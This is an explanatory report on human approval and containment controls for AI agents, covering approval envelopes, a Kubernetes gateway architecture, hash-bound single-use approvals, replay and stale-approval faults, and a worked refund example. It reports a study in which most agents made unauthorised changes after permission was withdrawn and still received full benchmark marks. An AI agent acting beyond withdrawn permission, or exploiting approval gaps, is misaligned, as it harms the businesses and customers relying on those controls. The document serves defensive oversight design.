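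Separate conditions avoid this, because a good answer to one question can't make up for a bad answer to another. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent consults a person when any one of three conditions is met: its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no warnings, a weighted score makes the same decisions as separate mandatory checks only if each warning has enough weight to cause a refusal by itself.

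But the *Guide* counts sending an email as irreversible, so its rule would require a person to review every reply from a customer-service agent. The choice of control also has to depend on how often an action occurs. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes that an accountable person approve a class of actions in advance, with limits, when there are too many to review or no time to review them. Ghanem calls this an envelope and restricts it to actions that the organisation can reverse soon enough. For example, a security system could block suspicious network addresses without individual approval if the blocks expire automatically. When the volume grows, Ghanem would widen the envelope rather than have people approve faster and less carefully. The framework is a proposal, and Ghanem sets out how others could refute its hypotheses.

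A reviewer also needs time and knowledge. Under Zabolotnii's rules, review is available only if a qualified person can answer before the deadline. If nobody can, the action waits or stops, and silence never counts as approval. Ghanem suggests planting known faults among the requests to measure how many a reviewer catches.

### An architecture for agents on Kubernetes

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across a cluster of machines. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) presents a reference architecture for agents that maintain such clusters. The architecture assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, so the limits must be enforced outside the model. The agent has no direct connection to the cluster's server. Its requests go through a gateway that checks the tool and its arguments, and the server then applies its own rules.

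How much an agent may do alone depends on the type of action and on where it happens:

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose, such as drafting a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the draft before it takes effect |
| Act, such as restarting a service | Automatic | The system notifies someone | A person approves |
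| Destroy, such as deleting a workload | A person approves | A person approves | The server refuses |

Suppose a shop's live checkout service starts producing errors. One agent, with read-only tools, summarises the logs. A second agent, which never sees the raw logs, proposes a restart. The gateway holds the request and shows the engineer on duty the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the effect. If the engineer approves, the gateway forwards the request, and the cluster's server checks it again before restarting anything.

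Each agent and session also has budgets for tool calls, changes, tokens and money. A circuit breaker hands the incident to a person if the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing, if the gateway keeps rejecting its requests, or if a change doesn't reduce the problem it was meant to fix. For example, if the checkout errors come from a database elsewhere, the breaker stops the agent from restarting checkout over and over. A budget would stop the agent only after it had used up its allowance.

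Podala Narasimha maps ten classes of threat to the controls meant to stop them and works through four scenarios on paper, but does not test the design or measure attack success rates, delays or costs. One of the experiments left for later would measure how many approvals each incident needs and how long they take. Those figures matter a great deal because the design sends every direct change in production to a person.

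The sample policies don't fully match the table. The table lists a restart in development as automatic, but the sample gateway policy has no rule allowing one, so the gateway would refuse it. Podala Narasimha describes the policies as illustrative and lists inconsistency between policies as a remaining risk.

### Tying an approval to one exact call

When the engineer approves the restart, the system records a hash of the tool's name and arguments, and the gateway forwards only a call whose hash matches. A request to restart the billing service, or to shut checkout down, has a different hash, so the agent can't use this approval for either. The approval also expires, after 15 minutes in UT Austin's version, so the agent can't save it for a later incident.

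Some developers prioritize convenience instead. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy treats approval of a shell command as permanent for that project or command, but asks again if a later command looks suspicious.

An agent can make the same call twice even when its approval has a hash and an expiry time, so each approval in *Agenra* covers at most one call. The call uses up the approval even if the tool fails. A payment could still be repeated, though. If a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the agent tries again and the system issues a fresh approval for what it treats as a new request. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) calls this semantic replay. To prevent it, the system has to keep a lasting record of what the person authorised, however many approvals it issues. *AGATE* (2026) describes authorisations that can also limit the amount per call, the total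 amount and the number of uses.

The facts behind an approval can change as well. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories about faults in three agent products, all since fixed. In five, the approval still applied after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. Checking a hash of the command wouldn't detect a rewritten script, because the command stays the same. In the other 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. Santos-Grueiro selected advisories that showed such faults, so they don't indicate how common the faults are.

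Santos-Grueiro also ran agents on three customer-service tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and withdrew permission just before the agent made its first change. Without a permission check at that moment, four of the five models made the unauthorised change in all 12 of their runs. The benchmark gave them full marks because it checked only the final database. With the permission check in place, no unauthorised change went through. The agents could not have known the permission was gone, so only the service that made the change could have stopped it.

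### An illustration: refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer 2,000 customers a day and handle their refunds. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Action | Number a day | Control | Human decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | 2,000 | The credential covers only the customer in the conversation | 0 |
| Draft and send replies | 2,000 | Replies go only to that customer, and staff read a sample later | 0 |
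| Refund up to $50 | 200, averaging $12 | Automatic, within $50 per customer per month and $3,000 a day in total | 0 |
| Refund from $50 to $500 | 20 | A person approves the exact refund, and the payment service allows at most 30 a day | 20 |
| Delete an account | 4 | The agent can only file a request, and a person makes the deletion | 4 |

The agent can't unsend a bad reply, but most bad replies do little harm, and there are too many replies for a person to check each one. Account deletion is rare and permanent, so the agent's credential doesn't allow it and a person must approve each deletion.

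It is harder to choose a control for small refunds. Customers complain when a refund is wrongly refused, but they have little reason to report money they receive by mistake. Under Malhotra's rule about quiet failures, all 200 small refunds would therefore go to a person. The shop accepts the risk of mistaken refunds because the amounts are small and capped. It can also make mistakes easier to spot by comparing each day's refunds with the goods that customers returned. The limit per customer prevents someone from splitting a large claim into many small ones.

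If every automatic refund were wrong, the shop would lose $3,000 in a day. If the person also approved 30 bad refunds of $500 each, the largest possible loss would be

$3,000 + 30 × $500 = $18,000

The shop could lose at most $3,000 a day without a human mistake. Its staff make 24 decisions a day, which takes two hours at five minutes each, compared with 224 decisions if they had to approve every refund and deletion. But fraudsters with enough accounts could take the full amount every day, or $90,000 in 30 days, so somebody should investigate whenever refunds reach the daily cap.

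Now suppose each decision takes ten minutes, but the reviewer still has only two hours. That is enough for 12 decisions, and 24 arrive. If 12 of the 20 larger refunds are under $100 and average $75, the shop could raise both the automatic limit and the monthly limit per customer to $100. This leaves eight refunds and four deletions, which fit into two hours. The daily cap has to rise by 12 × $75 = $900, to $3,900. With fewer refunds to approve, the shop can lower the maximum number of approved refunds from 30 to 12. The largest possible loss falls to

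$3,900 + 12 × $500 = $9,900

but more of it can now happen without anyone making a decision. The alternative is to pay for two more hours of review. At $30 an hour this costs $60 a day, and it saves at most $900 on a day when everything goes wrong. Leaving aside occasional bad refunds on normal days, the extra review would pay for itself only if such days came more often than about once in 15, even if the reviewer caught every bad refund.

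A rise in refunds requires a different change. Suppose a faulty product doubles small refunds to 400 a day, worth $4,800 in total. The agent reaches its cap after about 250, and the other 150 would take the reviewer more than 12 hours at five minutes each. Rushing them would defeat the purpose of the review. A manager could add a separate allowance of $2,400 a day that covers only the faulty product and expires after a week. The most the shop could lose to automatic refunds would rise to $5,400 a day, but one decision by the manager would replace 150 reviews a day. A person would still decide on account deletions in either case.

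### Containment first or judgement first

The shop set its limits first and let the agent judge claims inside them. Anthropic likewise advises developers to design containment into the environment before steering the model's behaviour, citing its phishing exercise and the upload of files through an approved address. IMDA also prefers fixed limits, with more monitoring or human review where the limits are less reliable. The drug company MSD allows agents autonomy only if they are contained, and is building policy enforcement into its gateway before it enables the highest levels of autonomy.

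The case for starting with judgement is that the right limit often doesn't exist or would block too much. A rule can cap a refund at $50, but deciding whether a vase arrived broken takes judgement. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards can work best for risks that are hard to define in fixed rules. Removing a permission altogether, as with the cleanup agent's deletions, leaves a person to do the legitimate work. Anthropic also concedes that the model layer has to take over where limits in the environment aren't available, and it built auto mode for that situation.

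*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would let operators relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability. This works well for frequent, low-stakes actions. After 1,000 correct refunds in a row, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which a shop can tolerate when each refund is worth $12. The same record would be poor grounds for letting an agent delete production databases, because a low error rate doesn't reduce the damage from a single error.

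Containment should come first wherever the worst case is intolerable, even if a person then has to do some of the useful work. Where the operator could absorb the worst case, the work a strict limit blocks may be worth more than the harm it prevents, and judgement can be the main control. The choice also depends on who would be judging. Anthropic advises matching the strength of isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent, since limits that protect office workers may needlessly slow down experts.
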